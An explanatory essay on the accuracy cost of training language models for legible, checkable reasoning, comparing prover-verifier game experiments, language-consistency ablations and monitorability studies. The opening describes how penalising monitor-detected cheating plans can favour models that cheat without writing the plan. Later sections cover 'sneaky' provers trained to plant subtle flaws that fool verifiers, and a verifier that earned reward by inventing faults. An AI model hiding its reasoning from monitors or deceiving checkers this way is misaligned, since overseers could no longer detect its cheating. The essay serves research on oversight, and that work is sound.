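Rewarding only correct answers can let a model's chain of thought drift into text that is hard to follow, but it creates no incentive to hide anything, because the reward doesn't depend on what the chain of thought reveals.

That can change once developers reward the text as well. Suppose they reward a coding model for passing tests and penalise it whenever a monitor finds a plan to cheat in its reasoning. If cheating is the easiest way to pass, the highest reward goes to a model that cheats without writing down the plan. The two rewards conflict because the model would lose some of its reward by openly describing how it passed. Xiong and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which training against a monitor could make reasoning harder to monitor.

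Some rewards on the text do not have this effect. A model that must write in English can still describe its plan. A reward for sound intermediate steps may even improve the answers, since sound steps are more likely to lead to a correct conclusion.

This distinction helps predict when training will encourage concealment, but it doesn't predict all loss of legibility. In OpenAI's correctness-only run, the text wasn't rewarded, so there was no conflict between rewards, yet the solutions still became unintelligible. Checkability training does reward the text, favouring solutions that convince the verifier. This is likely to reduce accuracy when the working that best leads the model to an answer differs from the text that the verifier scores highly.

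## Training for legibility and calculating the tax

Checkability training rewards the prover both for reaching the right answer and for convincing the verifier. The accuracy lost by adding the second reward depends on the details of both training runs and on which version of each model the researchers compare.

### One round of checkability training

Kirchner and colleagues trained the verifier on half of their problems and the prover on the other half. Each training round had a verifier phase followed by a prover phase.

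In the verifier phase, the verifier learns to compare pairs of solutions to the same problem. When one solution is right and the other wrong, training tries to maximise

log σ(V(right) − V(wrong))

V is the verifier's raw score, which can be any number, and σ is the logistic function, which turns the gap between two scores into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, and a gap of 2 in favour of the right solution gives 0.88. Adding ten to both scores doesn't change the probability, so the researchers add a small penalty on the square of each score to keep the scores centred near zero.

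The verifier is trained on the same number of solutions per problem in every round. In round 0, the starting prover writes all of them, with a few worked examples in its prompt. In later rounds, provers from earlier rounds write some of them, so the verifier's training data includes tricks that fooled earlier verifiers. Half of the solutions from each prover are right and half are wrong.

In the prover phase, the prover is randomly given either the helpful or the sneaky role. In the sneaky role, it is told to include a subtle flaw that changes the answer, supposedly as a study aid, and that it will get negative feedback if the flaw is too obvious. The verifier scores the solutions, a program checks the final answers, and PPO adjusts the prover. In the run that supplied solutions for the main human study, a round ended once the sneaky prover's wrong solutions scored as highly as the helpful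 prover's correct ones. According to OpenAI, training as a whole ends when the sneaky prover can no longer write wrong solutions that convince the verifier.

Both models restart from their original weights each round, and only the solutions carry over. The final helpful prover has therefore had only one round of reinforcement learning, but its verifier was trained on solutions from all the earlier rounds, including deceptive ones.

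In theory, this game has no tax. Kirchner and colleagues analyze a version where the verifier commits to its scoring first and the prover then gives its best response. They prove that the outcome is an equilibrium (neither side would gain by changing its strategy) exactly when completeness and soundness both hold. Their definition of completeness requires a right answer to every problem, so a helpful prover at equilibrium makes no mistakes. But in the proof, the prover can be any mapping from problems to solutions, including one that is always right. A real prover has limited ability, and training may never find the equilibrium.

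The proof also requires that every solution that fits the prover's role earn a higher reward than any solution that doesn't. The reward that worked best in practice does not meet this condition.

### How the reward treats correct solutions

Kirchner and colleagues call this reward signed relative convincingness, and describe it as the most effective one they tried for improving legibility. The prover writes a batch of solutions to one problem in one role, and the calculation has two steps:

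1. Subtract the batch's average verifier score from each solution's score. The result is the centred score.
2. If the centred score is above zero, the reward equals the centred score when the solution fits the role (right for the helpful prover, wrong for the sneaky one) and minus the centred score when it doesn't. If the centred score is zero or below, the reward is −1, whether the answer is right or wrong.

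Suppose a helpful prover writes four solutions with verifier scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and only the first is wrong. The average score is 0.5. The table compares the prover's rewards with those from correctness-only training and from correctness-gated convincingness, an alternative that gives the verifier's raw score for a right answer and a fixed −2 for a wrong one.

| Final answer | Verifier score | Centred score | Signed relative reward | Correctness-gated reward | Correctness-only reward |
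|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 2 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −2 | 0 |
| Right | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Right | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Right | −1 | −1.5 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The signed relative reward penalises two of the three correct solutions because the verifier scored them below average. The heaviest penalty still goes to the wrong solution that convinced the verifier. PPO compares each reward with the reward its second network predicted. If that prediction were −0.75, the average of the four rewards, training would encourage the second solution by 1.25, discourage the wrong first solution by 0.75, and discourage the two correct but unconvincing ones by 0.25 each. Correctness-only training would have encouraged all three correct solutions equally.

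A wrong solution can even earn more than a right one. If the first solution had been right and the second wrong, the second would have earned −0.5, more than the −1 for the two correct solutions below it. Kirchner and colleagues accepted this because they wanted the reward to put convincingness ahead of correctness, which they found helped training converge.

The correctness-gated reward follows the theory more closely, because a right answer always earns more than a wrong one as long as verifier scores stay above −2, but training with it went worse. The sneaky prover soon learned to give wrong answers but took longer to learn to make them convincing. The number of steps it needed to fool the verifier should have risen, but it fell between rounds 1 and 3. The researchers suspect that the two roles settled into different styles that the verifier could recognise, since a very small classifier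 could tell the roles apart throughout this training.

They did not show people solutions from the correctness-gated run, so their preference for the signed relative reward is based on how the training behaved. With better settings, the correctness-gated reward might produce solutions that people find just as easy to check.

### The helpful prover's results

The helpful prover became more accurate over successive rounds, and the contractors in the timed study judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end of training, they judged its solutions about as well as the starting model's. Kirchner and colleagues give these results only as graphs. Because legibility rose from round to round and only reached the starting model's level at the end, solutions from the early rounds must have been harder to check than the starting model's. Someone who stopped after one round could have lost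 both accuracy and legibility.

The final helpful prover was substantially more accurate than the starting model but less accurate than the correctness-only baseline. Its solutions were only as easy for people to check as the starting model's, so while accuracy rose, checkability training preserved legibility without improving it.

Samples from OpenAI show how the writing changed. One problem asks for the age of Shawna's father, who is five times as old as Shawna, who is three times as old as Aliya, who is 3. The starting model gave the two multiplications in two lines. After round 1, the prover repeatedly wrote that it was taking facts from the problem description. After round 5, it worked through the three ages in order and explained each multiplication. All three versions reach 45. The last is longer than the first, so the training did not simply favour short solutions.

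The sneaky prover's errors changed too. One wrong solution from round 1 multiplied 5 by 9 and got 36. One from round 3 gave Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75, where every multiplication is correct but the first uses the wrong number. Kirchner and colleagues also had GPT-4 rate small portions of the sneaky solutions. The average rating rose over the rounds, while the rating of the worst portion stayed very low. The later solutions were sounder overall, with the flaw confined to a smaller part of the text.

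The main human study left out these deliberate deceptions, so the finding that legibility returned to the starting model's level applies only to a model's honest mistakes.

### Points, percentages and errors

The legibility tax has two standard forms:

tax in percentage points = baseline accuracy − accuracy after checkability training

tax as a share of baseline accuracy = tax in percentage points ÷ baseline accuracy

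In round figures, the tax in the 2024 experiment is 80 − 60 = 20 percentage points, or 20 ÷ 80 = 25% of the baseline's accuracy. "The tax is 20%" is ambiguous because it could mean 20 percentage points or 20% of the baseline's accuracy.

The loss looks larger when measured in errors. The baseline gets 20 problems in a hundred wrong and the checkable model gets 40, so errors double. That figure is more useful to someone who has to catch each mistake or bear its consequences. If wrong answers are simply discarded, the more useful figure is the loss of a quarter of the right answers.

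OpenAI uses a fourth measure, the share of the accuracy improvement that remains when a model is trained for legibility, and puts it at half. Calculating this share also requires the starting model's accuracy, which for the 2024 experiment is only estimated, at about 40%.

Small errors in reading the graph also affect the calculated tax. If the true accuracies were each two points from the round figures, the tax could be as low as 16 points (78% minus 62%) or as high as 24 (82% minus 58%).

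### Kim and Lee's reproduction

In a second case, Kim and Lee trained one copy of a small open model for correctness alone and another in a version of Kirchner and colleagues' game. They used the game-trained model as a comparison for their own proposal, which adds a separate translator. On 1,024 test problems, the starting model solved 9.6%, the correctness-only model 57.0% and the game-trained model 22.3%.

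| | Kirchner and colleagues (round figures) | Kim and Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | about 40% | 9.6% |
| Correctness-only baseline | 80% | 57.0% |
| After checkability training | 60% | 22.3% |
| Tax in percentage points | 20 | 34.7 |
| Tax as a share of baseline accuracy | 25% | 61% |
| Share of the training gain lost | about 50% | 73% |
| Wrong answers per 100 problems | 20 → 40 | 43.0 → 77.7 |
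| Growth in wrong answers | × 2.0 | × 1.8 |

Kim and Lee's tax is larger in points, as a share of accuracy, and as a share of the gain. It is slightly smaller when measured by the growth in errors, because their baseline already got 43% of the problems wrong. Anyone comparing two published taxes should therefore recalculate both from the raw accuracies.

The 34.7-point gap was measured on 1,024 test problems, so the random selection of problems gives it a margin of error of about four points either way. A gap this large is very unlikely to come from the choice of test problems. The margin doesn't include how much the result would change if Kim and Lee repeated the training, and they report only one accuracy figure per method.

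Kim and Lee changed several parts of the original method:

- **Models.** The prover was Meta's Llama-2-7b-chat, with about 7 billion parameters, and the verifier was Alibaba's Qwen2-1.5B, with about a fifth as many. Kirchner and colleagues used two GPT-4-family models of undisclosed size, with a thousandfold difference in pretraining compute.
- **Optimiser.** Kim and Lee replaced PPO with REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, which compares each attempt's reward with the average reward of the other attempts at the same problem. They used four attempts per problem and trained only a small set of added weights.
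- **Verifier's training.** Their verifier learned to label single solutions as right or wrong, where the original learned from pairs.
- **Reward.** They divided the centred scores by their standard deviation. Scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 then lead to the same rewards as scores of 0.02, 0.01, 0 and −0.01, so a tiny preference by the verifier can count as much as a strong one.
- **Sneaky role.** They told the sneaky prover the right answer, so that it didn't have to solve the problem in order to avoid the solution. They made this change and the change to the reward because training was otherwise too slow.
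- **Prompts and data.** They wrote new prompts and used 16,000 problems from GSM8K-Aug, half for each model.
- **Length of training.** They stopped in round 4, after the sneaky prover had failed for eight passes through the data to match the helpful prover's verifier score.

This stopping point resembles OpenAI's rule, which ends training when the sneaky prover can no longer deceive the verifier. But a sneaky prover may also fail because it has learned slowly, and Kim and Lee did not run separate attacks to find out why theirs failed. In the first two rounds, the helpful prover's accuracy began to fall after a certain number of steps. If the same happened in round 4, and the 22.3% comes from the end of that round, the long training needed for the sneaky prover to succeed may have increased the tax.

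Kim and Lee also suggest that accuracy suffered because the prover couldn't reason before starting its proof. The prover in the 2024 experiment couldn't either, since its chain of thought was also the solution being checked, so this limitation alone doesn't explain why the two taxes differ.

Averaging the two taxes, 20 and 34.7 points, would not give a reliable typical value, because two results are too few. The experiments also differ in too many ways to attribute the gap between them to any one difference. In the 2024 experiment, which had the 20-point tax, people could check the trained model's solutions about as well as the starting model's. Kim and Lee did no human evaluation, so it is unknown how much legibility their training gained for the 34.7 points of accuracy it lost. Together, the two results make it less likely that the tax is peculiar to OpenAI's models, because accuracy also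 fell short of the baseline in Kim and Lee's independent attempt with other models and a modified method.

### The cost of reasoning in one language

The comparison is simpler when the reward targets one feature of readable text, such as a consistent language. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* describes an ablation, an experiment that removes one component to measure its effect. DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter model from the R1 family for about 5,000 steps, once with a reward for keeping the chain of thought in one language and once without it.

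Language consistency fell during training without this reward and stayed stable with it. Accuracy on AIME, the school mathematics competition, was comparable in the two runs, but performance on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, was slightly worse with the reward. DeepSeek gives no figure for the loss. Its graph of the programming results runs from about 38% to 50%, so the gap can't have been more than about 12 points at any stage, and DeepSeek's phrase "slight degradation" suggests it was much smaller.

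The accuracy loss was probably small because the reward required little change in the model's outputs. The corresponding graph for language consistency goes no lower than about 86%, so the model mostly used one language even without the reward. The result therefore can't show that training for legibility in the fuller sense would reduce accuracy only slightly.

DeepSeek's result suggests that mixing languages helps a model a little, at least in programming. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (Wang, Lange and colleagues, 2025) cites a contrary finding from *Logic-RL* (Xie and colleagues, 2025), that answers to logic puzzles were more accurate when the reasoning did not mix languages. The two findings may be compatible, because Wang and colleagues found that models mix languages more on harder problems. Answers with unmixed reasoning could have been more accurate because the problems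 were easier.

To separate the effect of the writing system from the effect of problem difficulty, Wang and colleagues controlled which script a model could reason in. While the model reasoned, they blocked every token outside the permitted script, such as the Latin alphabet or Chinese characters, and then let it write its final answer freely. They tested three models from the R1 family, with 14, 32 and 70 billion parameters, on English puzzles about islanders who either always tell the truth or always lie, and on translations of those puzzles into five other languages.

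On English, French and Chinese puzzles, the models were about as accurate when restricted to reasoning in the puzzle's own script as when unrestricted. Readers of those languages could therefore have reasoning in a familiar script with little or no loss of accuracy. Forcing the models to reason in a different script, such as Chinese characters for an English puzzle, lowered accuracy.

On Arabic, Hindi and Japanese puzzles, the models did best when they reasoned in Latin or Chinese script and worst when they reasoned in the puzzle's own script. On Hindi puzzles, switching to Latin script raised accuracy by 44% to 115%, depending on the model. A Hindi speaker who required the models to reason in Devanagari would therefore give up at least 31% (1 − 1/1.44) to 53% (1 − 1/2.15) of their Latin-script accuracy.

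These losses come from restricting a finished model, whereas the legibility tax comes from training. A model trained on plenty of Hindi reasoning might lose less accuracy. Restricting script also controls language only coarsely, since English, French and Spanish all use Latin script. Still, the experiment shows that the same readability requirement can reduce accuracy very little for some readers and a great deal for others. Wang and colleagues also found that DeepSeek-R1 still mixed languages despite its training, so DeepSeek accepted the loss it reported for only a partial fix.

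### What can distort a tax figure

Each training run produces a series of models, and the tax depends on which one researchers choose from each run. The best-known problem with the baseline is that its accuracy drops when solutions reach the length limit. The checkable model can also lose accuracy during training. In Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, the helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, possibly because it shared its weights with the sneaky prover. If a prover peaked at 64% and finished the round at 60%, the tax against a baseline of 80% would be 16 points at the peak and 20 at the end.

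Choosing the peak isn't necessarily fairer, because the sneaky prover becomes most convincing late in a round, and an earlier version of the helpful prover might be less legible. A fair comparison would plot accuracy against judged legibility for several versions of both models. This would show whether an early version of the baseline offered the same legibility at higher accuracy.

#### Tuning

A training method can look worse than it is because nobody has found good settings for it. In an example from DeepSeek's supplement, unrelated to legibility, PPO performed considerably worse than DeepSeek's own method on mathematics problems when one setting had its usual default of 0.95. The setting controls how far PPO relies on its predictions of reward instead of actual outcomes. With the setting at 1.0, PPO nearly caught up. In a legibility study, a poor setting like this would look like a tax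 if only the checkable model had it, and would hide some or all of a real tax if only the baseline did.

Checkability training has more settings to tune than correctness-only training because it uses two models and a changing mixture of data. Kirchner and colleagues say that they did not tune all their settings thoroughly. They mainly adjusted the shares of solutions from earlier rounds, choosing values that made the verifier harder to fool rather than values that made the prover more accurate. They used the defaults from ChatGPT's training for the optimiser, the learning rate and the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Better settings might reduce the tax, but they might also increase it by raising the baseline's accuracy.

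#### Stopping rules and unfinished answers

The two runs in the 2024 experiment also had different stopping rules. The researchers trained the baseline for a fixed 8,000 steps, but ended each round of the checkable run when the sneaky prover had caught up with the helpful one. They report no qualitative difference between rounds that ended this way and rounds of fixed length, but a difference too small to affect the general pattern could still change the tax by several points.

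If the prover and the baseline train for the same number of steps, with batches of the same size, the prover gets half as much practice at solving problems correctly. It spends the other half of its attempts in the sneaky role, where training rewards wrong answers. Researchers could instead match the number of attempts in the helpful role or the total compute, and the two choices could give different taxes.

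When Kim and Lee's correctness-only model reached its limit of 2,048 tokens without giving an answer, they added a short text that forced it to give one. In the 2024 experiment, a solution cut off before its answer received no credit. Forcing an answer can raise the measured accuracy of a model that writes long solutions, so a comparison needs to apply the same rule to both models.

#### One easy dataset

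Both measurements of the full tax come from grade-school word problems, which Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge are relatively easy and have quite standardised solutions. The steps that find the answer to such a problem are often the steps a teacher would write down, which may keep the tax low. Producing a proof or a large computer program might take a long, untidy search, and training a model to show only checkable steps could then reduce accuracy more.

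An easy test also limits how large the tax can look. If a baseline solves 97% of the problems and the checkable model solves 95%, the tax is two points, even if the gap would be wider on harder problems. In that case, the rise in errors from 3% to 5% is a better warning than the drop in accuracy.

The starting model also had an advantage on this dataset because its earlier fine-tuning included some of the GSM8K training problems. When Kirchner and colleagues repeated checkability training with a model without mathematical fine-tuning, training progressed similarly. This suggests that the method does not depend on the head start, but the repeat run did not provide a second figure for the tax. They also did not test whether legibility learned on these problems carries over to other subjects.

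## Whether the tax shrinks with scale or better training

Both Kirchner et al. and Kim and Lee measured a loss of accuracy, but neither team isolated its cause. Several features of checkability training could be responsible: the prover has to find and justify the answer in one text, it is trained to produce deceptive solutions as well as honest ones, its reward prioritises convincingness over correctness, and its verifier may be poorly matched to it. A developer can change any of these and still have a single model that both solves problems and explains its solutions. If such a change removed the loss, the tax would be a fault of the training method rather than an unavoidable consequence of legibility.

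### One text for finding and justifying the answer

In both experiments, the verifier scored everything the prover wrote. Suppose a prover began the flatmates' paint problem by working out a cost per square foot, then gave up and counted gallons instead. The false start might help it reach the right answer of $75. But if the verifier gave lower scores to solutions with false starts, training would discourage false starts even when they helped.

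The prover could instead write a private chain of thought followed by a separate proof, and the verifier would read only the proof. Kim and Lee propose this for future work. If accuracy then rose to the baseline's level, the loss would have come from using one text for both reasoning and proof, and a second model would be unnecessary.

The pressure to be legible might still affect the private text, because the same weights produce both texts and training on the proof could change how the model reasons. The prover would also write more for each problem, so a fair comparison would have to give the baseline the same total length.

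### Helpful and sneaky roles in the same weights

Because one model plays both roles, each update that makes it better at deceiving also changes the weights it uses to answer honestly. This could explain why the helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round. Training two separate provers would remove the interference.

Kirchner and colleagues trained sneaky provers with their own weights, but only to attack verifiers that had already been trained. To learn how much of the tax comes from sharing weights between the helpful and sneaky roles, they would also need the accuracy of a helpful prover that was never trained to deceive. They could measure this by freezing the final verifier and training a new prover against it only in the helpful role.

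Over a full training run, two provers with separate weights might drift into different styles, and the verifier could then learn to recognise the styles instead of checking the solutions. Sharing weights may help prevent this.

### Putting correctness before convincingness

The main reward penalises correct solutions that the verifier scores below average, which could clearly reduce accuracy. The correctness-gated reward mostly avoids this, but training with it went worse. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the prover's two roles, helpful and sneaky, stayed too easy to tell apart. If so, a later sneaky prover might have fooled the verifier by writing in the helpful style.

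The correctness-gated reward may not have been tested fairly. The researchers reused a mixture of solutions from earlier rounds that they had tuned for the main reward. The number of steps the sneaky prover needed to succeed also began to rise again from round 5, which suggests that more rounds might have produced a robust verifier. The experiment shows that this reward made the verifier harder to train, but the researchers published no tax figure for it, so we don't know whether putting correctness first would reduce the tax.

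### A verifier that is too weak or too similar

Kirchner and colleagues also varied the size of the verifier, measured by its pretraining compute relative to the prover's.

| Verifier's compute relative to the prover's | Training | Prover's accuracy | Legibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Unstable | Poor | Poor |
| 1/1,000 to about 1/60 | Much the same across the range | Rose over the rounds | Matched the starting model's at 1/1,000, the size in the main human study |
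| Equal | Verifier did not become harder to fool | Strong | Poor |

With the smallest verifier, the prover's text was wrong as well as unclear. When asked for the age of Shawna's father, which is 45, one prover wrote at length about introducing useful concepts and notations, gave 3 × 5 as 190 dollars and concluded that someone had paid 385 dollars. The researchers suspect that a verifier this limited may be unable to check solutions at all, in which case its scores would reward features of the text unrelated to correctness.

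The researchers suggest that a verifier as large as the prover is harder to make robust because a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model similar to itself. In the run with a verifier this large, the helpful prover stayed accurate, but its solutions were hard to follow. A developer who reported only that accuracy might seem to have avoided the tax, even though the training had failed to preserve legibility.

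The researchers acknowledge that poor settings could explain both failures. They tuned the mixture of earlier solutions for the 1/1,000-size verifier, then used it for the other sizes. The runs at the two extremes also used fixed rounds of 8,000 steps, unlike the main run. The human judgements of solutions from the equal-sized run come from the flawed pilot.

Training went similarly for verifier sizes between the extremes, so it gives no sign that a larger verifier reduces the tax. Larger verifiers did lead to higher peak accuracy in the variant where the prover had no roles and was rewarded only by the verifier's score. This is expected, since the prover in that variant gets information about correctness only from the verifier, and a better verifier gives better information. In the main training, a program also checks the final answers, so a larger verifier may help less.

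In the same variant, verifiers with about 1/300 to 1/100 of the prover's compute gained the most robustness from repeated rounds. Smaller verifiers and those as large as the prover gained less. So a middle range worked best with two different rewards, although the range differed between them.

### Larger provers

Kirchner and colleagues kept the prover at one size while varying the verifier, and Kim and Lee also used a single size of prover. Neither experiment can show whether a larger prover loses more or less accuracy, and the two differ in too many other ways for comparing them to help. Anthropic's 2021 study found that the alignment tax faded as models grew, but it gave the models a long prompt rather than retraining them to write differently.

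The verifier results are also harder to interpret because the prover was fixed. The verifier with 1/10,000 of the prover's compute was small both relative to the prover and in absolute terms, and either could have caused the failure. If the ratio matters, a verifier that works at 1/1,000 will stop working once the prover's compute grows tenfold, whereas a verifier that can check grade-school arithmetic should stay useful however large the prover becomes if only absolute ability matters.

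Kim and Lee provide a little evidence that the size ratio between verifier and prover is not the whole explanation. In a preliminary run, they tried a verifier with 0.5 billion parameters, about a fourteenth of their main model's 7 billion, and legibility improved only slightly. That verifier was larger relative to its prover than those in the successful middle range, though the comparison is inexact because parameter counts and pretraining compute are different measures. The verifier may have been too weak for the task.

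Researchers could separate these explanations by training provers of several sizes, each with a copy trained only for correctness. They would train each prover once against a verifier shared by all sizes and once against a verifier scaled up with the prover. The same people should judge all the solutions, because human readers do not become more capable as the model grows. A larger verifier might keep the training stable but be a worse stand-in for those readers.

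### Paying in compute instead of accuracy

The closest evidence on scale concerns monitorability. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), which summarizes the paper *Monitoring Monitorability*, describes a family of models whose pretraining compute varied a hundredfold. OpenAI trained them all by reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks, then ran each at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long a model reasons before it answers.

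The researchers measured monitorability with 13 evaluations in 24 environments. In some, they changed a model's circumstances and tested whether a monitor could work out from the chain of thought why the model's behaviour had changed. In others, the monitor had to identify which method the model had used, or predict whether it was cheating. They measured capability as the average success rate on graduate-level science questions, AIME mathematics problems and competitive programming.

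OpenAI expected large models to be harder to monitor at a given level of capability, because they perform more computation for each token and can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Its results suggest that a developer can run a smaller model for longer, instead of a large model at low effort, and get reasoning that is easier to monitor at comparable capability. OpenAI calls the extra compute this requires a monitorability tax.

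Suppose the large model uses 10 units of compute per token and the small one uses 1. The large model solves 70% of a set of problems by writing 1,000 tokens on each, which takes 10,000 units per problem. The small model also solves 70%, but it has to write 20,000 tokens on each, which takes 20,000 units. Using the small model for better monitoring therefore doubles the compute per problem without changing accuracy.

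A developer willing to use 20,000 units of compute could instead let the large model write 2,000 tokens. If that raised its accuracy to 73%, the small model would be three percentage points less accurate for the same compute. OpenAI also uses "monitorability tax" for this loss of capability, which it describes as small. Choosing the small model can therefore require more compute for the same accuracy or reduce accuracy for the same compute.

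Lower accuracy gives users more wrong answers, whereas extra compute costs the operator money and may delay each answer but doesn't make it worse. OpenAI's comparison leaves out this delay. An operator can also limit the extra compute to cases that need it. OpenAI found that asking a model follow-up questions about its answer, and monitoring its reasoning as it replied, generally improved monitorability. An operator could do this only for suspicious answers.

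The accuracy loss in the legibility experiments can be expressed as an amount of extra compute only if extra compute restores the accuracy. Leike measures alignment tax this way, but neither legibility experiment included this calculation. A natural test would have the checkable prover write several solutions and the verifier choose one, increasing the number of solutions until accuracy matched the baseline's 80% or stopped rising.

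OpenAI's scaling result does not apply directly to legibility, because its monitors did not have to judge whether solutions were right. Longer reasoning gave the monitors more evidence, but a person with 45 seconds to judge a solution would have more to read. OpenAI also trained each model only once, and it says the medium-sized one looks like an outlier, perhaps by chance. The capability tests resembled the training tasks, so the trade-off could differ on unfamiliar tasks.

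More reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily make monitoring harder. In two of OpenAI's large training runs, monitorability rose early and then changed little. OpenAI cautions that much larger runs could still reduce it.

### When better text comes with better answers

The tax could be zero or negative if the training that improves a model's text also improves its answers. The simplest case is feedback on individual steps. If a program marks only the final answer to the paint problem, the feedback shows that $100 is wrong but not where the prover made the mistake. A judge who marks each step can point to the division that gave 3.25 gallons, so the same mistake provides more information for training.

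*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman and colleagues, 2023), an early example of this approach, used costly step-by-step human supervision to train models to solve mathematics problems, as Kirchner and colleagues describe it. People can judge a step only if they can follow it, so this supervision may also favour legible writing. But any gain in accuracy could come from the additional human labels. Measuring the tax would require a baseline trained with equally informative feedback but no pressure to write clearly, which is hard to arrange when the feedback is about the written steps.

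#### Proofs that the model checks itself

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write mathematical proofs in ordinary language. They argue that rewarding final answers is not enough in mathematics, because a model can reach a right answer by faulty logic and many theorems have no numerical answer to check. Their verifier reads a proof, lists its faults and scores it 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it is fundamentally flawed.

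An early version of the verifier could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while inventing the faults. The researchers therefore trained a second checker to judge whether the faults were real and justified the score. With this feedback, the second checker's average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores for proofs stayed equally accurate.

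The model that writes the proofs also has to assess them. If its output follows the required format, its reward is

0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (accuracy of its own score) × (quality of its self-analysis)

The accuracy term is 1 minus the gap between the score the model gives its own proof and the verifier's score. A model that writes a worthless proof and correctly explains why it fails earns 0.24, but it earns nothing if it claims the proof is perfect. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment earns 1, so the model's best strategy is to find and fix faults before it finishes.

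With extensive search, the final model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. Mathematical experts graded the proofs. For each problem, the search began with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each proof, or 4,096 analyses in all, and continued for up to 16 rounds of revision. The model achieved high accuracy with rigorous proofs, but this took considerable compute.

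These results show that rewarding rigour is compatible with strong performance, but they do not measure a legibility tax, because Shao and colleagues compared their model with other developers' systems and not with a baseline trained only for correctness. It isn't clear what that baseline would be for proofs. Unlike a word problem, a proof has no separate final answer that can be right while the working is unreadable, so a reward for a correct proof already depends on the text.

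The training also did not favour proofs that weaker readers could check. The proof writer started each round of training from the verifier's weights, so the two models were the same size. In Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, solutions were accurate but poorly legible when the verifier was as large as the prover. A proof can pass a check by an expert or a strong model and still be too condensed for a student to check.

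Shao and colleagues found that when their model failed to solve a problem, it usually identified the real faults in its own proof. They also found that judging whether a reported fault is real is easier than finding one unaided. An honest self-analysis could therefore help a weaker reader reject a bad proof, though nobody has tested this by giving such readers proofs with and without the analysis.

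#### Reasoning that predicts the answer

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, trained models to write reasoning that is more informative about their answers. For each question, a model writes several chains of thought, each with an answer. The reward is high when an answer is more probable after its own chain of thought than after the others. Suppose an answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 after each of three alternatives. The average of the four is 0.35, and the natural logarithm of 0.8 ÷ 0.35 is about 0.83. The reward is this number divided by the answer's length in tokens. It doesn't use labels for whether the answer is correct.

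The researchers applied this training to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and to a version they had first trained to give correct answers with shorter reasoning. The table shows accuracy on science questions (GPQA-Diamond), questions across 14 subjects (MMLU-Pro), and 60 AIME problems. For the rows after monitorability training, the researchers used the looser of two limits on how far the model's answers to a given chain of thought could change.

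| Model | GPQA-Diamond | MMLU-Pro | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.4% | 78.6% | 77.9% |
| Original, after monitorability training | 49.6% | 79.0% | 80.8% |
| Shortened reasoning | 44.3% | 75.5% | 58.8% |
| Shortened reasoning, after monitorability training | 46.6% | 76.7% | 64.2% |

Monitorability training left the original model's accuracy roughly unchanged. Its accuracy on AIME rose by 2.9 points, or fewer than two problems out of 60. Shortening the reasoning, by contrast, made both the answers and the written reasoning worse. A language model rated each chain of thought from 0 to 4 on whether an unaided person could follow it and whether it contained all the necessary reasoning. The score combining these two ratings fell from 3.79 to 3.48 on GPQA-Diamond. Monitorability training then recovered 56% of that loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length.

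In the shortened model, accuracy and readable reasoning fell together and partly recovered together, so the two need not always conflict. This is weaker evidence of a negative tax, because the training started from a model the researchers had deliberately damaged. Anwar and colleagues also report better-rated reasoning for the original model. But the paper's scores for that model are 3.79 before training and 3.64 to 3.66 afterwards. These apparently come from separate scorings, so they can't be used to confirm the gain.

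The reward also doesn't encourage solutions in which a reader could spot a mistake, since a chain of thought that leads unmistakably to a wrong answer gets the same reward as one that leads to a right answer. No people rated the text, and the table only compares one model before and after extra training. A copy given the same amount of extra training for correctness alone might have improved more on AIME. That difference would be a tax, but the table doesn't include such a copy.

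## Separating the solver from the explainer

A developer can also train separate models to solve problems and to explain the solutions. Kirchner and colleagues propose training a solver to reach the right answer by whatever chain of thought works best, then an explainer to turn that chain of thought into a solution people can check. They suspect that the trade-off they measured was too pessimistic because one text had to do both jobs, and that with two models, legibility might reduce accuracy less, or not at all. They left the idea for future work, and Kim and Lee tested a version of it in 2026.

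### What an explainer can leave out

An explainer can leave out the solver's false starts. If a solver finds the factors of 8,051 by trying one divisor after another, the explainer only has to write 83 × 97 = 8,051.

Kirchner and colleagues compare their training to verification for NP, a class of problems where a reader with the right proof can quickly confirm a "yes". For example, it is easy to check that a school timetable has no clashes, even if finding the timetable took a long time. But there may be no short proof that a timetable without clashes is impossible, and an explainer might then have to repeat much of the solver's search. Separation should therefore help most where checking an answer is much easier than finding it, and grade-school word problems are only slightly easier to check than to solve.

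The proposal also has a safety motive. Kirchner and colleagues worry that any training pressure on a chain of thought could teach a model to hide its intentions, as well as limit its performance. With a separate explainer, developers can leave the solver's text unrewarded and train the solver only for correctness. But its text may then become hard for people to follow, so the explainer has to work from reasoning that its readers couldn't use themselves. It can tidy up the solver's argument or write a new proof of the same answer. Either could be legible, but a new proof would not show how the solver found the answer.

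### Kim and Lee's decoupled game

Kim and Lee call their method a decoupled prover-verifier game. They first train a solver for correct answers alone and then stop changing it. Two other models, a translator and a verifier, play the game:

- In its faithful role, the translator receives the problem and the solver's solution. It has to write a convincing solution that ends in the solver's answer, whether or not that answer is right.
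- In its sneaky role, the translator also receives the correct answer and has to argue convincingly for a different one. It can adopt a mistake the solver made or invent its own.
- The verifier reads the problem and the translated solution, without the solver's original, and estimates the probability that the final answer is right.

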